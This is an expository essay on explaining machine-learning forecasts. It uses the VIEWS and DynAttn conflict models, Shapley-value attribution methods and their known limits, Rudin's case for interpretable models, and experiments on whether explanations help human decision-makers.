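Shapley values divide a forecast among the model's inputs but leave the model as complicated as before. Developers who want people to be able to follow the whole model can fit a simpler copy to its forecasts or build a simple model from the start. Researchers have tried both approaches for forecasting armed conflict. The VIEWS team publishes simple copies of its model alongside the monthly forecasts, while DynAttn's developers present their newer system as interpretable without a simpler copy.

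### How VIEWS makes a forecast

VIEWS makes a separate forecast for each country, covering only deaths in fighting that involves at least one government. ViEWS's *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes the method in detail, as applied to Africa and the Middle East. The figures here describe that 2022 version. The team has since rebuilt its software and moved to a newer model, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of its funders.

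The team built 48 models by training different algorithms on different groups of inputs. One group covers conflict history, including deaths in each of the past six months, the time since violence last reached a given level, and fighting in neighbouring countries. Other groups cover political institutions, economic development and the news. For the news, a program sorts the content of 3.5 million newspaper articles into 15 topics. All the models include last month's deaths, because wars tend to continue. Most consist of decision trees, often 100 to 300 per model. Some models first estimate the chance of any deaths, then the number if there are any, and multiply the two.

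VIEWS then combines the models into an ensemble, giving some more weight than others. To choose the weights, the team trained the models on data up to 2012 and compared their forecasts with what happened from 2013 to 2016. A search program started with 100 random sets of weights, recombined the ones with the lowest errors, and repeated this 500 times. Hegre (2023) explains in *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system* that the team also trains separate models for every forecast horizon. A person would have to follow thousands of trees to trace the reasons for a single forecast.

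### Fitting a simpler copy

To build a surrogate, the team fits a generalised additive model that predicts the ensemble's forecasts from one or two inputs. Unlike a linear regression, this model can fit curved relationships. The team fits it to the ensemble's forecasts whether or not they turned out to be right.

The usual measure of fit is the share of the variation in the forecasts that the surrogate reproduces:

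$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (f_i-s_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i-\bar f)^2}$$

Here *f_i* is the ensemble's forecast for country *i*, *s_i* is the surrogate's, and *f̄* is the ensemble's average forecast. VIEWS measures all three on a logarithmic scale so that the largest wars don't dominate the score. A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that gives every country the average forecast scores 0. The formula doesn't include actual deaths, so a surrogate could score 1 by copying a useless model.

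ViEWS found that a country's most recent death toll was enough to reproduce about 91% of the variation in forecasts six months ahead and about 87% at 36 months. A surrogate, or simplified copy of the model, based on democracy and infant mortality reproduced about 17%. The team uses infant mortality as a proxy for poverty. Forecast deaths rose with infant mortality. They were highest for countries scoring about 0.2 on an index of liberal democracy, roughly Ethiopia's score, and lower for countries scoring above or below that.

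The Sudan desk officer can learn from the 91% that the forecasts largely restate how many people have died recently. That isn't necessarily a fault, since research teams in a 2020 forecasting competition hosted by VIEWS struggled to do better than predicting no change. But most of the variation is between countries, so the figure does much less to explain why Sudan's forecast doubled in a month than why it is higher than Norway's.

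The analyst also can't treat the percentages as shares of the forecast. VIEWS publishes surrogate results for conflict history, neighbouring conflict, infant mortality, population and democracy, each as a number of deaths per country and month. *What drives the VIEWS forecasts?* warns that these numbers don't add up to the main forecast, and that they describe the model and not the world. Each surrogate uses only one input, so it also picks up the influence of anything correlated with that input. If poor countries have more wars, infant mortality will predict the ensemble's forecasts even if the ensemble doesn't use it. Hegre's slides list importance scores of 0.877 for conflict history, 0.505 for conflict news, 0.360 for neighbouring conflict, 0.212 for population, 0.123 for democracy and 0.117 for infant mortality. The slides don't define these scores, but their sum of about 2.2 could easily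 result from fitting each input separately when the inputs overlap.

A surrogate can reproduce 17% of the variation in the forecasts from democracy and infant mortality, but that figure may mean little, because a surrogate can draw on inputs that don't make the forecasts more accurate. In another test in the 2022 report, the ViEWS team removed each model from an equally weighted ensemble and checked whether the error rose or fell. Models built around democracy or development data mostly made the ensemble worse.

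### When a close fit misses the important cases

In the ViEWS data, 87.5% of country-months have no conflict deaths, so a surrogate can fit very well just by separating countries at war from countries at peace.

Suppose a model covers 100 countries. It forecasts 147 deaths next month, or 5 on the log scale, in each of ten countries at war, and none in 88 peaceful countries. The other two have also been peaceful, but their news coverage has turned ominous, so the model forecasts 19 deaths in each, or 3 on the log scale. A surrogate based only on recent deaths can't separate those two from the 88, so it gives all 90 the same forecast, close to zero. It still reproduces 93% of the variation in the model's forecasts, slightly more than the VIEWS surrogate does. But among the 90 countries without recent deaths it reproduces none of the variation (*R*² = 0), and it forecasts almost no deaths in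 the two where a war may be starting.

An early-warning unit probably cares most about those two countries, since the ten wars are already well known. In the 2022 forecasts, ViEWS listed Guinea, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the countries with a relatively high risk despite little recent violence. An agency can check for this problem by calculating the fit separately for countries with and without recent deaths. An analyst can also compare the main forecast with the conflict-history surrogate for her own country. If the main forecast is much higher, something other than the latest death toll has probably raised it, and she can look for the cause.

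The ensemble is also weakest in these cases. Hegre says that the onset of conflict is very hard to forecast and that the project's main accuracy measure tends to favour models that predict no change. When VIEWS forecast between 3 and 10 deaths twelve months ahead, the median outcome was one death. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a forecast in that range would therefore often explain a forecast that was too high.

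### Regressions and explainable boosting machines

If the VIEWS team fitted its surrogate curves to actual deaths instead of the ensemble's forecasts, the curves would themselves be a forecasting model. No one would need to ask whether they explained the forecasts faithfully, because they would produce the forecasts.

Sparse regression is the simplest model of this kind. It multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, with a penalty on large coefficients that sets many of them to zero. An analyst gets a short list of inputs and can calculate each one's contribution by hand. An input missing from the list may still be useful for the forecast. If this month's and last month's food prices carry the same information, the penalty may keep one and drop the other more or less by chance. A plain regression also assumes straight-line effects, so it can't show an effect that levels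 off.

An explainable boosting machine replaces each coefficient with a curve:

$$g(\hat y)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The function *g* puts the forecast on a suitable scale, such as log-odds, and *β₀* is a starting value. Each *f_j* is the curve for one input, and each *f_jk* is a surface for a pair of inputs. To fit the curves, the program cycles through the inputs repeatedly and trains very small decision trees on one input at a time, correcting a little of the remaining error at each step. It then adds up the trees for each input to get a single curve that an analyst can see on a graph. Finally, it adds surfaces for a limited number of pairs. In the hunger example, the extra risk when drought and high food prices coincide could have its own term, whereas Shapley values split it between the two bars.

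Such graphs can reveal a model's mistakes. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on hospital records, and it predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was because doctors had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment improved their chances. Anyone who used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The mistake was visible on the graph, and a developer could correct that term without changing the rest of the model.

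These models become harder to read as they grow, because a person can study ten curves but hardly a hundred. They also still divide credit among correlated inputs, as Shapley values do. An explainable boosting machine can't represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs unless a developer constructs an input for it.

### DynAttn

DynAttn puts a readable filter in front of an unreadable neural network. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, tested it on data prepared for a Canadian defence competition that covers both forecasts and machine-generated explanations. They trained a separate version for each country, using 123 inputs. The model first multiplies each input by a gate, a non-negative number, and a penalty like the one in sparse regression pushes gates towards zero. The network, which has almost 900,000 parameters, then uses about four years of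 gated inputs to forecast deaths and estimate the probability that they will reach a threshold, such as 25 in a month.

Iacus and colleagues also test the 10% of inputs with the largest gates in two ways. To measure an input's influence on the forecast, they raise the input by 10% and record the percentage change in the forecast, called an elasticity. To measure how useful the input is for accuracy, they set its gate to zero and record how much the forecasting error grows, a test often called ablation.

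The size of a gate measures neither, because the network later multiplies the gated inputs by other numbers. Suppose one input has a gate of 2 and the network then multiplies it by 0.1, while another has a gate of 0.2 and the network multiplies it by 1. The two have the same effect, although one gate is ten times the other. DynAttn's penalty applies only to the gates, so larger numbers later in the network can make up for a small gate. Attention weights have the same problem. They set how much the network draws on each month, but later layers can amplify or cancel that month's contribution.

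For Russia, Sudan and Israel, Iacus and colleagues found large gates on deaths at many lags, but high elasticities at only a few of them. Ukraine's forecast responded most to life expectancy, and the forecasts for Mexico and Rwanda responded most to the efficiency of industrial water use. The paper describes these as structural features of the countries. But annual statistics like these change slowly, and each version of DynAttn is trained on one country, so the network may be using them much as it would use the date.

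The charts make the scores easy to misread. They show each country's scores divided by the largest one, so some input always scores 1 (or −1), even where every effect is tiny. For Rwanda, the paper describes removal scores above 0.4 for child stunting and several measures of past violence as a 40% rise in error. If those scores come from the rescaled chart, they mean more than 40% of the largest effect in Rwanda, and the rise in error could be almost any size. The elasticity scores are also easy to misread, because the 10% increase is applied after each input is converted to a distance from its own average, so it lowers any value that is below average.

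The forecasting results look impressive. Iacus and colleagues compared DynAttn's forecasts for August 2024 to July 2025 with those of VIEWS and DynENet, a sparse regression refitted as new data arrive. The table gives each model's typical error in deaths per country per month.

| Months ahead | DynAttn | VIEWS | Sparse regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 282 | 438 |
| 3 | 175 | 726 | 407 |
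| 6 | 249 | 396 | 453 |
| 12 | 278 | 505 | more than 10²⁷ |

DynAttn had the lowest country-level error at all twelve horizons. On a grid of cells about 50 kilometres across, it beat VIEWS at ten of the twelve.

However, the developers ran this test themselves, and each horizon covers a single month. This measure of error also gives huge weight to the worst wars. A model that missed one country by 3,900 deaths and forecast the other 190 perfectly would have an error of 282, the same as VIEWS one month ahead. Ukraine averaged almost 4,800 deaths a month. The comparison may also be unfair to VIEWS, because the test counts all organised violence, while the standard VIEWS forecasts cover only fighting that involves a government. Mexico had 10,029 deaths in the test year, and VIEWS lists it among the countries with the most violence between non-government groups, so some of the measured error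 may come from deaths the forecasts were not meant to cover.

The sparse regression was hardly tested fairly either. Its training succeeded for only 103 to 112 of the 191 countries, depending on the horizon, and at four horizons its typical error was over 100 million deaths. Any agency would cap such forecasts. The results are good evidence that this program failed on this dataset, but they can't show how well a carefully built readable model would have done.

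### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument against post hoc explanation in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She points out that an explanation which matched a model everywhere would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the reader usually can't tell where, as with the two countries in the invented example.

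Rudin also denies that people generally have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. Many models often fit such data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some are likely to be simple. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A rule of a few lines using age, sex and number of prior offences was about as accurate. She adds that people need to combine a score with facts that it leaves out, which they can do only if they know what is already in it. Similarly, a desk officer who has just heard about a ceasefire in Sudan needs to know whether a forecast already takes it into account before adjusting the forecast.

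Research on conflict forecasting gives some support to the claim about accuracy. *The role of theory in conflict prediction* compares models of communal violence in West Africa whose inputs come from different theories, and finds that their accuracy differs only when researchers limit them artificially. This suggests that many models can do about equally well, but it doesn't show that any of them is simple.

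The ViEWS report contains a more direct test. The report describes a model that puts each country into one of four states (peace, escalation, conflict or de-escalation), estimates the chance of moving between states, and forecasts deaths in each state. The team built one version entirely from regressions and another from random forests. The table compares the two versions' mean squared errors, on the log scale, with those of an equally weighted ensemble of all the models.

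| Months ahead | Regressions | Random forests | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 36 | 1.29 | 0.74 | 0.55 |

The regressions were more accurate than the random forests up to three months ahead and equally accurate at six months, so Rudin is right that a more complex algorithm needn't forecast better. But the ensemble was more accurate than both at every horizon. The regressions' error was 13% higher than the ensemble's at one month and more than twice as high at 36 months. The team had not yet tested whether differences like these could be due to chance. The regressions are also only loosely readable, because they use about 40 inputs and several equations, and the simpler regressions the team tried did not perform well.

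Using a readable model sacrificed little accuracy in the Bank of England's unemployment test, where gradient boosting beat the linear regression by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neither result establishes how large the loss would be for other forecasts, but both suggest that an agency should measure it rather than assume it is large or zero.

### Is an approximate explanation good enough for screening?

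Rudin's strongest examples concern people whose liberty depends on a score, whereas VIEWS estimates risk for countries, and its forecast is usually only one of several things that officials consider. PRIO reports that organisations working in crises use VIEWS forecasts when making decisions, although it rarely learns what part the forecasts play because of political sensitivities. If an analyst is only choosing which ten countries to study more closely, a rough explanation may be good enough, because the closer study can correct it. She would then gain more from the ensemble's better accuracy than from a fully readable model.

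This reply is reasonable for a watch list, but less so as people play a smaller part in the decision. PRIO is also working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization on a protocol that would, as far as feasible, feed VIEWS forecasts automatically into decisions about early funding for food crises. If a forecast can trigger funding without anybody reviewing the forecast, officials have to find the model's mistakes beforehand. They would want to know what the model does when a death toll arrives late or a new war begins, and a surrogate that is accurate mainly for old wars can't be used to find out. A readable model would make this easier to check if people actually read it, and experiments would need to test whether they do.

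### Running both

Rudin also proposed, more mildly, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate an interpretable alternative would be. An agency could go further and run both models every month. This might take VIEWS little extra work, because its 2022 set-up already included the regression version among its 48 models. The team would only have to publish that forecast separately.

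Suppose the regressions forecast 40 deaths in a country and the ensemble forecasts 400. The analyst can work out how the regressions produced 40, then look for what might explain the gap, such as a combination of warning signs that the regressions don't capture or an error in the data. If both models forecast 400, the regressions show her one way to calculate that number, though the ensemble may have calculated it differently. Agreement is also weak evidence that the number is right, since both models were trained on the same past wars.

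The agency could record which model's forecast was closer to the outcome each time the two disagreed. One country would supply too few cases to learn much, but a few years of forecasts for all countries might show, for example, that the ensemble is usually better on long-running wars but no better on new ones. The agency would also have to decide in advance which forecast counts for official purposes. Otherwise, staff can choose whichever forecast supports the decision they already wanted to make.

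## How an accurate-looking explanation can mislead

An explanation of a model's forecast can mislead an analyst in two ways. It may misstate how the model works, for example by attributing the forecast to an input the model never uses. Or it may describe the model correctly, but the analyst may take it as a claim about the world, for example that changing an input would change the actual outcome. Developers can reduce the first problem by choosing and testing their explanation methods carefully, but the second remains even when an explanation is perfectly faithful to the model.

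### One price series, entered twice

Suppose a hunger model has two inputs, this month's food price and an exact copy of it from a second data feed. The model uses the price and ignores the copy. Its average forecast is 20% and its current forecast is 70%, so the attributions must add up to 50 percentage points.

The model forecasts 70% from the price alone. Its forecast from the copy alone depends on whether the developer fills in the missing price using records that match the copy's value (the conditional method) or all records (the interventional method).

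With the conditional method, every record that matches the copy also has this month's price, so the copy alone also gives a forecast of 70%. Whichever input comes first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 25 points when averaged over the two orders. With the interventional method, the copy alone gives the average forecast of 20%. It adds nothing in either order, so the price gets all 50 points.

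| Method | Forecast from price alone | Forecast from copy alone | Price's share | Copy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 70% | 70% | 25 | 25 |
| Interventional | 70% | 20% | 50 | 0 |

The interventional method has to run the model on impossible inputs. To get the forecast from the copy alone, the developer pairs this month's high value in the copy with lower prices from other months, although the two series are always equal. This does no harm here, because the model ignores the copy. But the training data contain no such records, so training doesn't determine what a model will forecast for them. Another model might happen to add 20 points whenever the copy is high and the price is normal. It would make the same forecast as the first model for every real district, but its forecast from the copy alone would be about 40%. The interventional shares would then be about 40 points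 for the price and 10 for the copy, while the conditional shares would stay at 25 each.

An analyst may not be able to tell from a chart's label which method produced it. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional method, but their Kernel SHAP software fills gaps from all the records, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. The original Tree SHAP estimates conditional values from the paths that training records took through the trees, but it would still give the copy a value of zero, because the trees hold no information about an input they never use.

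### Kumar's objections and the reply from SHAP's developers

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. The interventional method depends on how a model treats inputs that can't occur. The conditional method needs an estimate of how every group of inputs relates to the others, so the developer has to build more models, whose errors affect the bars.

Conditional attributions also depend on which inputs the developer counts. Adding a second price series with the same information to the earlier hunger model raised rainfall's share from 20 points to 23.3. Kumar and colleagues derive this effect in general terms and give a fairness audit as an example. If a harmless-looking input perfectly tracks a sensitive one, such as race, the audit will produce different figures depending on whether the auditor counts one input or both.

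Both methods face a further objection. If a model multiplies independent inputs that each average zero, every input gets an equal share of the result, whatever its value. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although 10 is much further from the average than 0.1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves a more serious failure: for some functions, exact Shapley values credit an irrelevant input and give a relevant one nothing. The proof does not establish how often forecasting models behave like these functions.

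Lundberg and Lee replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) that the two methods answer different questions, so neither is right in general. The interventional method is true to the model because it credits only inputs that the model uses, whereas the conditional method spreads credit among inputs that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

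A linear model of five-year mortality, based on survey data from 25,535 people, illustrates the difference between the interventional and conditional methods. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. When the researchers included body mass index in the explanation, the interventional method assigned it no importance, while the conditional method assigned it some because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. The researchers consider the conditional result useful because an auditor could use it to check whether a model depends indirectly on a characteristic that its developers removed.

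Their experiments are weaker support than they first appear. In one, they trained a model of loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution, and set up to ten of them to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. But in a linear model the interventional attribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$$

where *β_i* is the input's coefficient, *x_i* its value and *μ_i* its average. That is exactly how much the model's output changes when the input moves to its average, so the interventional ranking could hardly have lost. In the other experiment, they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and checked which ranking recovered more of the 40. The conditional one did. They got similar results by switching to a regression that itself shares weight among correlated genes and explaining it with the interventional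 method, which took seconds of computing instead of six hours.

The distinction is still useful to an agency. If the second price feed failed, the forecast wouldn't change, so the staff who maintain the data need the 50–0 split. An analyst who wants to know which published series help predict hunger could reasonably prefer 25–25. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting the attribution so readers can see both the model's behaviour and the dependencies among its inputs.

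The reply doesn't resolve the problem of impossible inputs, though. Chen and colleagues tested only linear models, which follow the same straight line on impossible inputs as on real ones, so their tests could not have revealed the problem. They also concede that attributions work best when inputs are independent, which wages, prices and unemployment are not.

### Which way the forecast would move

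When a model has a single input, that input's SHAP value is the present forecast minus the average forecast. Suppose two models use only food prices, and both forecast 70% today and 20% on average. Both produce the same 50-point bar for food prices. If prices rose by another tenth, one model might forecast 75%. The other might drop to 60%, because price rises of that size have usually brought emergency aid. The bar therefore gives an official no good reason to conclude that a further price rise would push the forecast higher, though she may read it that way.

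Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the forecast minus the average forecast. It is linear if it credits each input as if it were alone whenever the inputs' effects add up.

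Suppose an analyst has some rule for deciding, from the bar alone, whether a slightly higher price would raise or lower the forecast. Let sensitivity be her rule's worst success rate among models whose forecast would rise, and specificity its worst success rate among models whose forecast would fall. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the limit. To prove the limit, Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the present price and any length of bar, some model has both. They adjust the model's forecasts for distant prices until the average reaches the required value. An attribution of zero is no more reliable. They criticise a study of cancer trials for treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

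The theorem applies to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, but not to linear models, where an analyst can work out the direction from the bar and the input's value. It describes the worst case for reading one bar for one case. Defenders of SHAP can fairly answer that trained models may be better behaved than models built for a proof, and that the curves in the Bank of England's unemployment study combine attributions from hundreds of months, which gives the reader much more information than a single bar.

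Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether training models makes their attributions more reliable. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and picked 20 cases from each. They then checked whether attributions could be used to tell if raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output responded much to the input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did well on the three image datasets. The tabular data covered subjects such as wine, chess and the age of shellfish, and every model was a neural network. It is therefore uncertain how badly SHAP would do on a tree-based forecast of unemployment, but these results are a reason not to assume it would do well.

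Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. If an input matters, the chance of detecting this in *n* runs is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here *δ* is how far the input may move, *ε* is the smallest change in the output worth detecting, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With *δ* = 0.05, *ε* = 0.01 and *L* = 1, five runs give a 92% chance for a single input. For ten inputs changing together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed. The guarantee doesn't cover decision trees, whose forecasts jump, so an analyst using them should try price rises of several sizes. Even so, the analyst would get a more reliable answer to her question about food prices from a few runs of the model than from the bar.

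*Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a milder view of such results. It argues that asking which method is correct usually makes little sense, because each has different mathematical properties and developers have to choose which properties they want. It proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices. The checklist would help a technical reader, but an official who receives only the bar chart would still have to know which questions it can't be used to answer.

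### Several methods, one prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about whether the methods ranked the same inputs highest, in the same order, and agreed on whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

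The team then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. One dataset described 4,937 defendants by seven characteristics and gave the risk category that COMPAS had assigned to each. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the characteristics in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a loan dataset with twenty inputs. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for simple regressions.

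These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. An input with a steep gradient can get almost no credit from integrated gradients if its value is close to the baseline. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient and integrated gradients consistently disagreed, whereas the gradient agreed well with a smoothed version of itself. An analyst can avoid that kind of conflict by deciding whether she wants to know about slopes or contributions.

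In a second study, the team showed data scientists and academic researchers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they settled such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs of SHAP can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction from the same model, even when the model is very confident. This happens because the software samples groups of inputs, which Tree SHAP doesn't need to do. A developer can check whether this affects her own charts by running the software twice.

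### Equally accurate models with different explanations

If the developer retrained the price model, the new version might by chance use the copy instead of the original. Its forecasts would match the old version's in every month, but the interventional shares would switch from 50 and 0 to 0 and 50, and both charts would be faithful. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, even a perfect explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

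*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models and put every pair of inputs in order. In the price example, a faithful ranking puts the original series on top for the first model and the copy on top for the second. A ranking that fits both models has to leave the two series tied, as the conditional method does.

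The paper also derives how unevenly an algorithm may divide credit between two correlated inputs. For gradient boosting, its simplified formula gives a ratio of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would get about five times as much credit as the other, though the formula had to be adjusted to fit the paper's experiments.

Studies of trained models suggest that the effect is common. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) finds that equally accurate neural networks can produce noticeably different attributions. Changing the random numbers at the start of training makes the most difference, and changing the order of the data makes less. In genetics, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) takes as established that equally accurate models identify different genes as important, and shows that the range of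 settings researchers try during tuning can determine which genes they report.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* (Han, 2026) provides a milder example from policy research. Han modelled where American households lack broadband subscriptions, and the most important of the model's 65 inputs was a constructed one, income multiplied by education. When Han removed all 14 constructed inputs of this kind and retrained the model, it still explained 53% of the variation, but income now ranked first, and its average attribution rose from 0.018 to 0.030. An official would take a different main finding from each model's chart, though both would show that income and education dominate. Broad groups of inputs may therefore stay important when the model changes, even if individual rankings don't. Overlap between near-duplicate inputs may also explain why the Bank of England's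 models learned similar curves from ten chosen inputs but not from 97.

Kumar and colleagues note that a developer can also arrange explanations to hide what a model uses. An agency therefore shouldn't treat a supplier's explanations as an audit.

### A predictor is not a policy lever

Suppose the hunger model also counts food-aid deliveries. Agencies send aid where they expect trouble, so deliveries predict hunger well. In one district, the bar for deliveries shows that they add 20 points to the forecast. When the developer sets deliveries to zero and reruns the model, the forecast drops from 70% to 50%. The bar and the rerun both describe the model correctly. But if a ministry stopped the deliveries, families would have less to eat and hunger would probably get worse, even though the forecast would fall.

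Cutting deliveries would also have made the model's forecasts less reliable. The link between deliveries and hunger comes from years when agencies delivered more where need was greater. If officials cut deliveries to get a more favorable forecast, a low count no longer means that a district is doing well.

The word "interventional" makes this mistake easier to make, because the intervention changes only a number in the model's input, not anything in the district. Conditional attributions, which are true to the data, don't prevent the mistake either, because they would spread credit to anything that moves with aid deliveries, such as lorry traffic. Chen and colleagues could recover causes in their gene experiment because they had written the causes into the simulation. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attributions are causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely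 state and that hold even less often.

Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, set out what an official would need instead. A forecast estimates an outcome, while a policy decision depends on the difference between two outcomes for the same district *i*:

$$\tau_i=Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)$$

*Y_i*(1) is the level of hunger in district *i* if it receives aid, and *Y_i*(0) is the level if it doesn't. Nobody observes both. An analyst can check a forecast at the end of the season, but she can't see what the same season would have been like without the aid. To estimate *τ*, she needs an experiment or a defensible account of why some districts received aid and others with similar needs did not.

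Evidence of that kind is scarce. Rehill and Biddle cite a finding by the UK's National Audit Office that the government had robustly evaluated only 8% of spending and had not evaluated 64% at all. A bar chart is easy to produce and available every month, so officials may be tempted to use it in place of an evaluation, perhaps especially when it fits what they already believe.

Some researchers use machine learning to estimate *τ* itself, for example to find which groups gain most from a programme. This addresses the right question but makes explanation harder. In a case study of raising the school-leaving age in Australia, Rehill and Biddle found that existing explanation tools worked poorly for such a model, and that simplifying the model enough for people to read it increased its error unacceptably. A chart for a causal model shows which characteristics go with a larger estimated effect.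 If the estimate is biased because aid went to the worst-off districts, the chart will explain the biased estimate just as clearly.

### How the broadband study words its advice

Careful policy researchers know about this problem and word their findings accordingly. Han's broadband model predicts how far subscriptions fall below the national median in each of 83,359 census tracts, which are small areas used for official statistics. Tree SHAP then attributes each tract's predicted gap to income, education, age, rurality and other inputs. Han groups the tracts by these attributions into three profiles: a well-connected majority, an "Affordability-Limited Severe" group and a "Rural-Elderly" group.

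Han's recommendations are cautious. For the affordability group, Han writes that subsidies, income-adjusted pricing and training in digital skills "may warrant investigation". Han also describes the inputs as "associated" with a predicted gap, treats the profiles as exploratory, and lists first among nine limitations that SHAP values don't reflect causal relationships. This is much better than calling the top inputs drivers or structural features, as the DynAttn paper does with industrial water use in Mexico and Rwanda.

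The paper still makes causal claims. The label "Affordability-Limited" names a cause, but the model has no data on what broadband costs or where companies have laid cables. Han acknowledges that rurality stands in for competition, terrain and building costs, which the analysis can't separate. The paper nevertheless describes a federal programme's focus on infrastructure as "well-suited" to the rural group. The focus may well suit that group, but the attributions can't show that it does. A rural tract could have few subscribers because it has no cables, because its residents can't afford the service or because they don't want it, and the model could produce the same attributions in all three cases.

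Han also answers Rudin's objection to post hoc explanations by arguing that the mathematical guarantees of Shapley values make them faithful enough for screening areas, as opposed to judging individuals. This argument is partly sound, because closer study can correct a misleading bar in a Shapley chart, as it can with a conflict watch list, and the same ten inputs ranked highest in all five versions of the model that Han trained for testing.

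But the screening doesn't use the attributions. Han ranks tracts by predicted gap, and the top 10% contain 38.0% of the national shortfall, compared with 35.2% when officials pick the tracts with the lowest incomes. Ranking tracts by their actual subscription rates, which the census survey already reports, would capture 49.8%. Han recognises this and says the model is mainly valuable for showing which factors go with each tract's gap. The case for SHAP therefore rests on the attributions for particular tracts, where it is weakest. Among tracts with below-median subscriptions, the model explains only about 20% of the variation, so many of those attributions explain a poor prediction. Han also concedes that the guarantees don't determine how to divide credit among income, poverty and education.

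The profiles are also less stable than they look on a map. A second grouping method sorted the tracts very differently. Its agreement with the first was 0.29, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Han notes that the three profiles closely resemble a division of tracts into rural and non-rural, with the non-rural ones split by poverty. An official could make that division from two columns of census data. To choose between cables and subsidies, she would need data on where broadband is available, which Han plans to add, and trials of the programmes themselves.

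## What controlled experiments show about users' trust

Even a faithful explanation is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. To test this, researchers usually assign participants at random to see a model's predictions either alone or with explanations. They can then attribute a clear difference between the groups to the explanations. The participants are mostly crowd workers, paid a few dollars to judge things like house prices or loan applications. Their reactions are better evidence of how people in general respond to explanations than of how an economist who has followed the same forecast for years would respond.

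### The average effect of adding an explanation

The broadest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which every decision was either right or wrong. The pooled measure is the standardised mean difference:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_E-\bar{x}_C}{s}$$

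Here *x̄_E* is the average share of correct decisions among people who saw predictions with explanations, *x̄_C* is the same average in the comparison group, and *s* is the typical spread of scores within a group. Haag also applies a small correction for studies with few participants.

People given predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people given predictions alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a person given predictions with explanations would beat a randomly chosen unaided person about 64% of the time and a randomly chosen person given predictions alone about 53% of the time, where 50% means no difference.

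Most of the benefit therefore comes from the prediction. An agency that compares a new forecasting system with no system may see a large improvement and wrongly credit the explanations. The study of anaesthetists also left open how much the explanations added beyond the predictions.

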